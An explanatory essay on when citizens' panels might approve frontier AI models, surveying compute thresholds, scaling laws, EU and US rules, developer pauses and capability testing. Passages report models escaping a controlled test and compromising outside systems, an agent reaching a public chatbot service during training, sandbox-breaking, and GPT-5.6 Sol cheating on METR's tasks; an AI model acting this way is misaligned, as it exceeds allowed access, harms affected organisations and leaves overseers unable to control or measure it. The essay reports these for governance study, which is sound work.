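# When Should Citizens' Panels Approve Frontier AI? Training, Release or Wider Access

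## At which points could citizens approve a frontier model, and who decides there now?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. In mid-November 2026 the newest included Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and Gemini 4 Neon from Google, according to Zvi's weekly survey of the field. The companies that build these models decide when to train them, when to release them and how widely to share them. Some people would give part of these decisions to a citizens' panel, a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to match the population, who meet part-time to hear evidence, deliberate and decide. Such a panel could decide at several points, because a good deal of training, testing and company use lies between the plan for a model and its mass use.

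### One model from plan to mass use

A large part of a developer's initial budget is for computation. People in the field call this compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic on numbers written with a decimal point. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues liken the compute used for a task to the distance a car has travelled, and the chips' operations per second to the car's speed. If a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second without a pause, together they perform 10^20 per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real runs take longer because clusters lose time to breakdowns and to communication between chips.

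The training run that uses this compute has two parts. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output, to make the right answer more likely. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards the model for solving a problem, using a tool correctly or refusing a dangerous request.

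A new model usually goes through a stage of internal use before release, when the developer's staff have it write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Release is the first time people outside the developer can use the model, typically through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Any later change that gives the model more users, more tools or fewer restrictions expands access. The most far-reaching expansion is publishing the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware copy and run the model.

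An approval point is a moment in this sequence at which the model may not go further without a yes. Three stand out:

- the start of a training run above a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training computation above which a rule applies;
- the first release;
- each later expansion of access.

The start of a training run can serve as an approval point because a developer can estimate the compute in advance and others can verify the figure afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold only as a filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, since compute is an imprecise guide to harm. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first such threshold, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, by which time the European Union had put its own threshold into law. The three approval points of training, release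 and wider access leave out internal use. If a panel sat only at first release, the developer could use the model inside the company for as long as it liked before then.

### A panel drawn by lottery

Organisers choose the members of a citizens' panel by lottery, a method called sortition, usually in two draws. First, they write to a random sample of addresses and ask who would be willing to serve. Only a small share of people agree, and they tend to be more educated and more interested in politics than those who ignore the letter. The second draw corrects for this with quotas for age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion. If a third of adults hold a degree but 600 of 1,000 volunteers do, a panel of 90 has 30 places for graduates and 60 for everyone else. Each graduate then has a 5 per cent chance of a seat, and each of the other volunteers has a 15 per cent chance.

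Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, is a full-scale example of the procedure. The organisers invited 30,000 households and ended up with 108 members, balanced on the usual traits and on how worried they were about climate change. The members met over six weekends in 2020 and gave Parliament their recommendations, but they had no power to approve or refuse anything. The frontier-AI laws of the EU and the American states give panels chosen by lottery no role, not even an advisory one.

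### The developer's own decision

The developer decides at all three points today. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reproduces his post). The run moved from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*. Anthropic could have chosen not to delay. Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate, and Amodei himself would like the law to impose a pause of 60 to 90 days.

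Most leading developers bind themselves to some extent with a written safety framework. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The documents differ, but in each the company lists capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, describes the level at which each becomes dangerous, tests its models against those levels and names the safeguards each level requires. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so the company can apply them only once it has a model to test.

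The company that writes the framework also runs the tests, judges the safeguards and can amend the text. Anthropic has also published a compliance framework for California's law separate from its own scaling policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi interprets this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, prepare one submission for the law and another for real. Anyone who wanted a panel to enforce a company's own commitments would first have to settle which document contained them.

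### What the law asks at each point

Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, points out that a company needs more government approvals to build a data centre than it needs for the model it will train there. Sanger compares AI companies with drug makers, which cannot approve their own drugs, and with Boeing, which cannot certify its own aircraft. Legislators have so far chosen less strict measures for AI.

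The EU has gone furthest. Under its AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the usual American threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though the developer may contest the classification. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a run will cross it, so the notice can arrive during training. It must then test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission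 supervises developers in these ways, but they do not need its approval before they train or release a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold during post-training. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, about which the public otherwise learns very little.

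New York and Illinois have followed with their own versions. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's overview of the state rules in *United States*. These audits aren't tied to a model's launch, so a company could train and release a model between two of them. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He thinks mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

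The federal arrangements are voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme under which companies could give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, with a 30-day review window. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House finalised the framework for testing models' hacking capabilities in August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). It did not publish the text, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Outsiders therefore cannot check what standard, if any, a model has to meet.

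On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models with internal controls during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. The accord has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out, and the standards auditors should apply are still undecided. At a later meeting the signatories agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first review by the board committee by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

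The table sorts these rules by approval point and by what a developer owes there: a report, an audit or a request for permission.

| Rule | Start of a large run | First release | Expansion of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (10^25 FLOP) | Reporting: notice to the Commission | Reporting: documentation, plus the developer's own tests | Reporting: serious incidents; the Commission can seek a restriction or recall |
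| California, SB 53 (10^26 FLOP) | None | Reporting: transparency report | Reporting: incidents, and a new report if the model changes substantially |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | Reporting: published safety framework | Reporting: incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audit: yearly from 2028, not tied to a run | Reporting: published safety framework; the same yearly audit | Reporting: incidents; the same yearly audit |
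| White House accord (voluntary) | Audit: controls during training | Audit: controls during deployment | Audit: controls during deployment |

No cell in the table requires a developer to get permission. The right-hand column also covers less than it appears to, because most of its entries concern incidents, which developers report after something has gone wrong. In California, a developer does not appear to need to file a new report when it opens an unchanged model to ten times as many users or connects it to new tools.

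### Proposals before the new Congress

The Congress that convenes in January 2027 could change this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably find them. The administration has opposed binding safety mandates, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. In early December there was still no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

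Few of the proposals would require developers to get permission. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release, and that Democrats are divided over whether AI companies should need licences. The exception is the bill to ban superintelligence, which would require developers to get a federal permit for advanced development.

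A power to stop a model in an emergency is more common. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a bipartisan SAFE AI Act. It combines civil penalties with emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and it lets states go further, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Unlike a release audit, an emergency power also covers training and internal use. But the developer doesn't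 need permission to proceed, as it would at an approval point, and an official who wants to stop the model has to show the danger.

Anthropic has taken two positions on government power to block models within a few weeks. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's draft bill would allow the Department of Commerce to halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for legislation that go well beyond the draft. According to Common Dreams, they include mandatory risk assessments before a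 company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, and independent tests with government power to block models that fail. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agreed with much of the essay but noted that the narrower draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has lobbied for, and he predicted that the company would keep opposing strong legislation.

### A general rule or a single case

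Whoever holds the power to approve frontier models can use it to set general rules or to decide single cases. A general rule sets requirements in advance for every developer. It might, for instance, bar anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until an outside laboratory has tested whether it helps people to make biological weapons. A single-case decision settles whether one particular model may go ahead now. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues for rules with thresholds as clear-cut as possible, because officials who judge case by case can punish companies they dislike. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to single-case decisions for a different reason. As Common Dreams reports, they argue that nobody can yet determine reliably how dangerous a given model will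 become, so case-by-case approval may end up giving official approval to dangerous work. Their objection also applies to many general rules, since somebody still has to apply the rule to each model. A rule about models that threaten more than 50 lives, for example, requires a forecast for each one. A citizens' panel could either set rules or approve individual models. To set rules, it would meet once, or every few years, and decide how much risk is acceptable and for what benefit, using evidence about the technology as a whole. To approve models, it would meet again for every large training run, release or expansion of access, and judge evidence about one model, most of which the developer holds.

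## What can be known before a training run begins?

Before a training run there is no model to test. A panel meeting then would have only the developer's plan, a forecast of what the plan will produce, and the record of the company's earlier models. This is thin evidence, but many of the people most worried about frontier AI want society to decide at this stage, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

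### The case for a decision before training

Developers let models run code and use tools during training and testing, and staff start working with a model well before its release. Several companies lost control of models at these stages in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its models had escaped a controlled test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations. Meta reported a similar incident, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. An OpenAI agent also gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας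 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Approval at release would have come too late to prevent any of these incidents. Refusing approval before training prevents such harm, as well as later theft or misuse of the model, because the model is never built.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, takes this reasoning furthest. By superintelligence he means swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing the approach to such systems does nothing about the danger, so governments should prohibit their development worldwide and let other AI work continue. If he is right, requiring approval at release would be useless, because the system could already overpower whoever refused it.

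In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, brought public consent into the argument with an open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reported more than 50,000 signatories soon afterwards, including five Nobel laureates.

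The letter contains no method for measuring buy-in. Supporters cite a poll in which 64 per cent of respondents wanted no superhuman AI until it was proved safe and 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. A reader quoted these figures in a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). A citizens' panel could measure buy-in among people who had heard the evidence. But a vote on whether to permit superintelligence at all would set a general rule, and somebody would still have to decide which training runs it covered.

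Legislators in Britain and the United States proposed bans in September 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can circumvent or disable the human authorities. Nobody can check a planned model against that definition, since it depends on what the finished system can do. The bill would therefore also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could be used to build such a system. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill, and the government replied that it was not the right approach. Private members' bills rarely become law without government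 support.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit developing and deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* reports that both bills would also oblige governments to seek a global treaty. Miotti himself accepts that a national ban leaves other countries free to build what it forbids.

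An older idea from AI safety circles is to have experts make the decision, under rules that depend on how much compute the run uses. Above a lower threshold, independent inspectors would monitor the run, test the model at intervals and be able to pause it. Above a higher threshold, a run could go ahead only if a supermajority of an expert board found its safety measures convincing and the representatives of all participating countries agreed. The thresholds would rise slightly every day on a fixed schedule, and fall when a discovery made training more efficient. A citizens' panel could replace the expert board or vote alongside it.

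Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He would still let the law block the training of models past certain capability thresholds if safety and security had not kept pace, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He and Miotti disagree about whether safety can catch up.

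OpenAI wrote that whether to proceed with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop their own successors, must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The company has not proposed a procedure for the public to make those choices.

### What compute can forecast

Before a training run begins, researchers can forecast one property of the resulting model, its loss, with some confidence. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers show the model text it has never seen, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average over the whole text. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have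 a loss of zero.

Loss falls as a power of training compute, a relationship that researchers call a scaling law:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the positive constants a and b by training a series of small models, then extend the curve to the size of the planned run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor is 0.5, that b is 0.05 and that a run of 10^26 FLOP gives a loss of 0.9. The part above the floor is 0.40. Ten times the compute multiplies that part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, reducing it to 0.36. Another tenfold increase reduces it to 0.32. Each step uses ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by slightly less, but a developer can predict the gain before the run begins, provided that the model's size and its training data grow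 in the right proportion.

Abilities are much harder to forecast. In November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. The table lists his figures, which OpenAI measured on its own code, beside the abilities he associates with them. The middle column converts each figure into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

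| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (still to come) | About 50% | Unknown |

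Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects further transformative abilities in the next range, but he does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He was arguing for perplexity as a shared measure, so he had good reason to claim more foresight if he had it. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the industry, who wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels.

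A model's overall loss may barely change when it acquires a dangerous skill, partly because loss is an average and most text has nothing to do with any particular dangerous skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on such a skill, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.5 as it acquires the skill. The overall loss then falls by 0.000045, too little to notice on a graph.

Steady improvement at each step of a long task also looks like a sudden leap in the result. If a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 100 attempts. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds 36 times in 100, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 82 times. Pistillo and colleagues describe such a leap in the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and the score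 then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Some researchers contend that these leaps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a nearly correct answer in mathematics is still wrong. The dispute matters less to a panel than it might seem, because even a smoothly improving skill can be forecast only after somebody has chosen it and measured its progress on smaller models. Nobody can do that for abilities they haven't thought to look for. A developer could tell a panel that the next model will probably be better than the last at most things, and perhaps forecast some skills it already tracks, but it could not assure the panel that the model will lack a particular dangerous ability.

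### How compute misleads

Compute is an even weaker guide to capability across different models and years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came later and was more capable. A panel that judged the two training plans by compute alone would have worried more about GPT-4.5.

Post-training explains much of the gap. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Zvi infers that the company's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the move to models that reason before they answer. That inference needs some caution, because Toby Ord, a researcher, suspects that the graph's shape is partly due to how loss was measured, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to measure with. Still, Pachocki himself lists reasoning among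 the things his measure misses, because it makes a model far more capable without changing its loss.

Reasoning also moves compute from training to use. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can often solve harder problems by writing more of them. The compute used for these steps doesn't count towards a training threshold. The same weights can therefore be unremarkable with a small compute budget and dangerous with a large one, and the developer may not have decided on the budget when training starts.

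Distillation is another way for a capable model to fall below a compute threshold. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's skill for a fraction of the compute. If the large model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one took 2 × 10^25, a threshold of 10^26 would cover only the large one.

Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years (four doublings), a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's lower threshold.

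OpenAI proposes instead to base limits on perplexity and other measurements, so that the limits account for gains in efficiency. Tenobrus, who works at the AI-testing non-profit METR but was speaking personally, called the measure "directionally much better than just compute". But according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code. Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date.

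Even a good measure of loss would serve a different purpose from a compute threshold, because a developer chooses its compute in advance but learns the loss only during training. A panel could use a loss limit to set the point at which a developer must stop and return to the panel, and both sides could use the scaling law to estimate roughly when that would happen.

### Which run needs approval?

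Training a frontier model involves a series of steps with no single beginning. A developer trains many small test models, then starts the large pre-training run, which it may halt to fix a fault and resume from a saved copy. Post-training follows in several stages. Some months later, the developer may train the same pre-trained model further to produce the next version.

There is no agreed way to count training compute. According to Pistillo and colleagues, estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and everything afterwards. The EU counts cumulatively, including fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would fall under a 10^26 threshold on the usual count but exceed it on the cumulative count.

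The older proposal for expert votes counts training compute most broadly. It covers a model's whole ancestry, including any earlier models that generated its training data, so it would catch distillation. But most new models descend from earlier ones and the total can only grow, so eventually almost every modest update would need a vote. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

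The definition matters because the companies delayed different kinds of training. Anthropic postponed pre-training, as the previous section described, while the training that OpenAI halted in August was reinforcement learning. A panel with power only over the start of pre-training would have had no say in OpenAI's case. To cover both, a rule would need one threshold for pre-training and another for later training, and it would have to specify whether a developer needs fresh approval to resume a run that it stopped for safety reasons.

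### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the best available evidence of what a developer can learn before it proceeds. In August, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened and attacked its research environments and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports two causes, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework. By then the company had a model it could test, so it was not forecasting from a training plan.

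During the delay, OpenAI ran smaller training runs and tests to observe how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend. A panel could ask for the same evidence before a large run because small runs are cheaper and easier to contain, though they are a weak guide to abilities that appear only at full scale.

In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A competitor that had kept training would have gained from OpenAI's pause, which is one argument for a rule that binds every developer.

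On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, ideally amounting to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries and defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. OpenAI applies the idea to training, before deployment. It concedes that a safety case for a frontier model cannot yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings new complexity, and it calls such cases an "aspirational north star".

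*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 in the Chinese financial press, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training. The documentation covers how the company trains models to behave well, contains them and monitors them. A different employee then looks for weaknesses in the argument, writes a dissent and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each have a veto. If staff leave a priority alert unanswered past a deadline, training pauses automatically.

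OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. Everyone with a veto works for the company, although auditors and a board-level safety committee would be able to see the documents.

By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before it was released, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it relies more on containment and monitoring during training because alignment is less certain at that stage.

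### What a panel could ask for

Whether a developer is ready for a training run is easily confused with what the model will be able to do. Outsiders can judge readiness by inspecting the developer's security, containment and conduct, all of which exist before the run starts. Any prediction of the model's abilities at that stage will be rough, for the reasons above.

The weight a panel should give to a developer's readiness depends on whether Amodei or his critics are right. Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends heavily on developers' choices, while Zvi doubts that careful operation with moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. A panel that approved a run solely because the developer was well prepared would be siding with Amodei.

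No existing document would serve as the panel's dossier. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal compliance assessments cover models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Developers' safety policies typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The training safety case comes closest to a dossier, and a panel could ask for the dissent along with it.

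The dossier would open with the developer's account of what the model is for, why an existing one would not do, and whether the company will use it to build the next one. On the last point, the panel could ask specific questions, such as whether the developer would observe the 60 to 90 days' wait that Amodei wants the law to impose. The developer could also supply the planned compute for pre-training and for later stages, the forecast loss, and a list of the models whose output it will train on. The panel could later use these details to check whether the company had gone beyond what it described.

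Companies can easily make evidence of their security look impressive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has identified and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That shows a lot of work, but a panel would learn more from the number and severity of the issues that remain, or from a report by outsiders the company hired to break in.

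OpenAI could describe its current containment arrangements, under which frontier training has no live internet access and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out. A panel could ask how often those attempts succeeded and how quickly staff responded to alerts. But the answers would cover only the models OpenAI already has, and the next one may be better at getting out.

A panel could use the previous model's record to judge how reliable the developer's claims are. Its members could compare what the company forecast before the last run with what the model turned out to do, and check which incidents the company reported, how quickly, and whether it kept its promises. This record becomes less informative as the gap between models grows, and the gap may be growing. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to carry out well-specified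 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

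## What can be known between training and release?

Once training ends, people can test the finished model. A panel meeting before the first release could look at how well it performs on difficult tasks, how easily testers get round its safeguards, and how it behaves when given tools and a job to do. How far the panel can rely on the results depends on who ran the tests, how long they had, and whether the model behaved as it would in ordinary use.

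### The comparison with medicines

Governments already require approval at this stage for medicines. In the United States, a company first tests a new drug for safety on a small group of people, then tries it on larger groups of patients, usually comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review the results, which normally takes most of a year. The company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it for a stated use.

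The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, attributes the FDA's power to its control over market entry. The largest technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense, but a drug company can't sell a drug without approval. A developer that needed a panel's approval to release a frontier model it had just paid for would be in a similar position, so it would have a strong reason to supply whatever evidence the panel asked for.

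*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a legal regime in which frontier AI needs approval before large-scale training and again before deployment. It lists running reliable experiments on models among the main difficulties, and recommends completing several preparatory steps before applying such a regime to frontier models.

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that the drug model would suit frontier AI if legislators copied it unchanged. The first of their four reasons in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) is that the product is hard to define. A drug is one molecule, but a chatbot consists of weights, instructions, filters and tools, and the developer can change any of them overnight. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so a panel would have to decide whether they were one product or two.

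Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about harm. If 3 in 1,000 patients on a drug have a heart attack, compared with 1 in 1,000 on the placebo, reviewers can estimate the extra risk and weigh it against the benefit. Nobody can run a trial to find out how often a model would help someone start an epidemic. Their remaining reasons are that harm from AI can spread to people who never used the model, and that many companies and users share in building and deploying it. But they think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

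Drug law also leaves a gap that matters more for AI. The FDA's power begins when a company wants to market a product, and the AI Now Institute asks whether a company that uses its system only internally is in the market at all. The institute also warns about the FDA's funding. By one 2022 estimate, fees from companies applying for approval paid for 65 per cent of the agency's work, and it has to account to those companies for how it spends the money. Outside testers who depend on a developer for payment or access are in a similarly weak position.

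### What the model can do

A capability test gives the model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. In one of Anthropic's tests, models look for 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of them, compared with 81.3 per cent for the older Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

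A score like this shows that the model has at least that much skill, but it may have more. Results depend on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's ability by refining prompts, supplying better tools and allowing more attempts. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, expected more elicitation would have raised the scores. Refusals also hide ability, because a model trained to decline dangerous requests will decline some test questions too. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes in some tests, which gives an upper bound instead.

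The company then decides by comparing the scores with a threshold in its safety framework, a step that is much less exact than the scoring. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people worked on biology problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. Zvi agrees with the conclusion but complains that Anthropic has not explained what higher number would have changed it, and he calls such judgements "a function of vibes". A panel could not check such a decision from the scores alone.

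In June 2026 METR struggled to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model broke the rules or exploited loopholes more often than any public model METR had evaluated. When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the time horizon was more than 270 hours. Leaving them out discarded data from some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

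Neither way of counting cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success overestimates a model that cheated because it was stuck. The high figure, which counts cheating as success, is also an extrapolation, since the longest tasks take a person about a day. If a panel had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed them under the high figure but not the low one.

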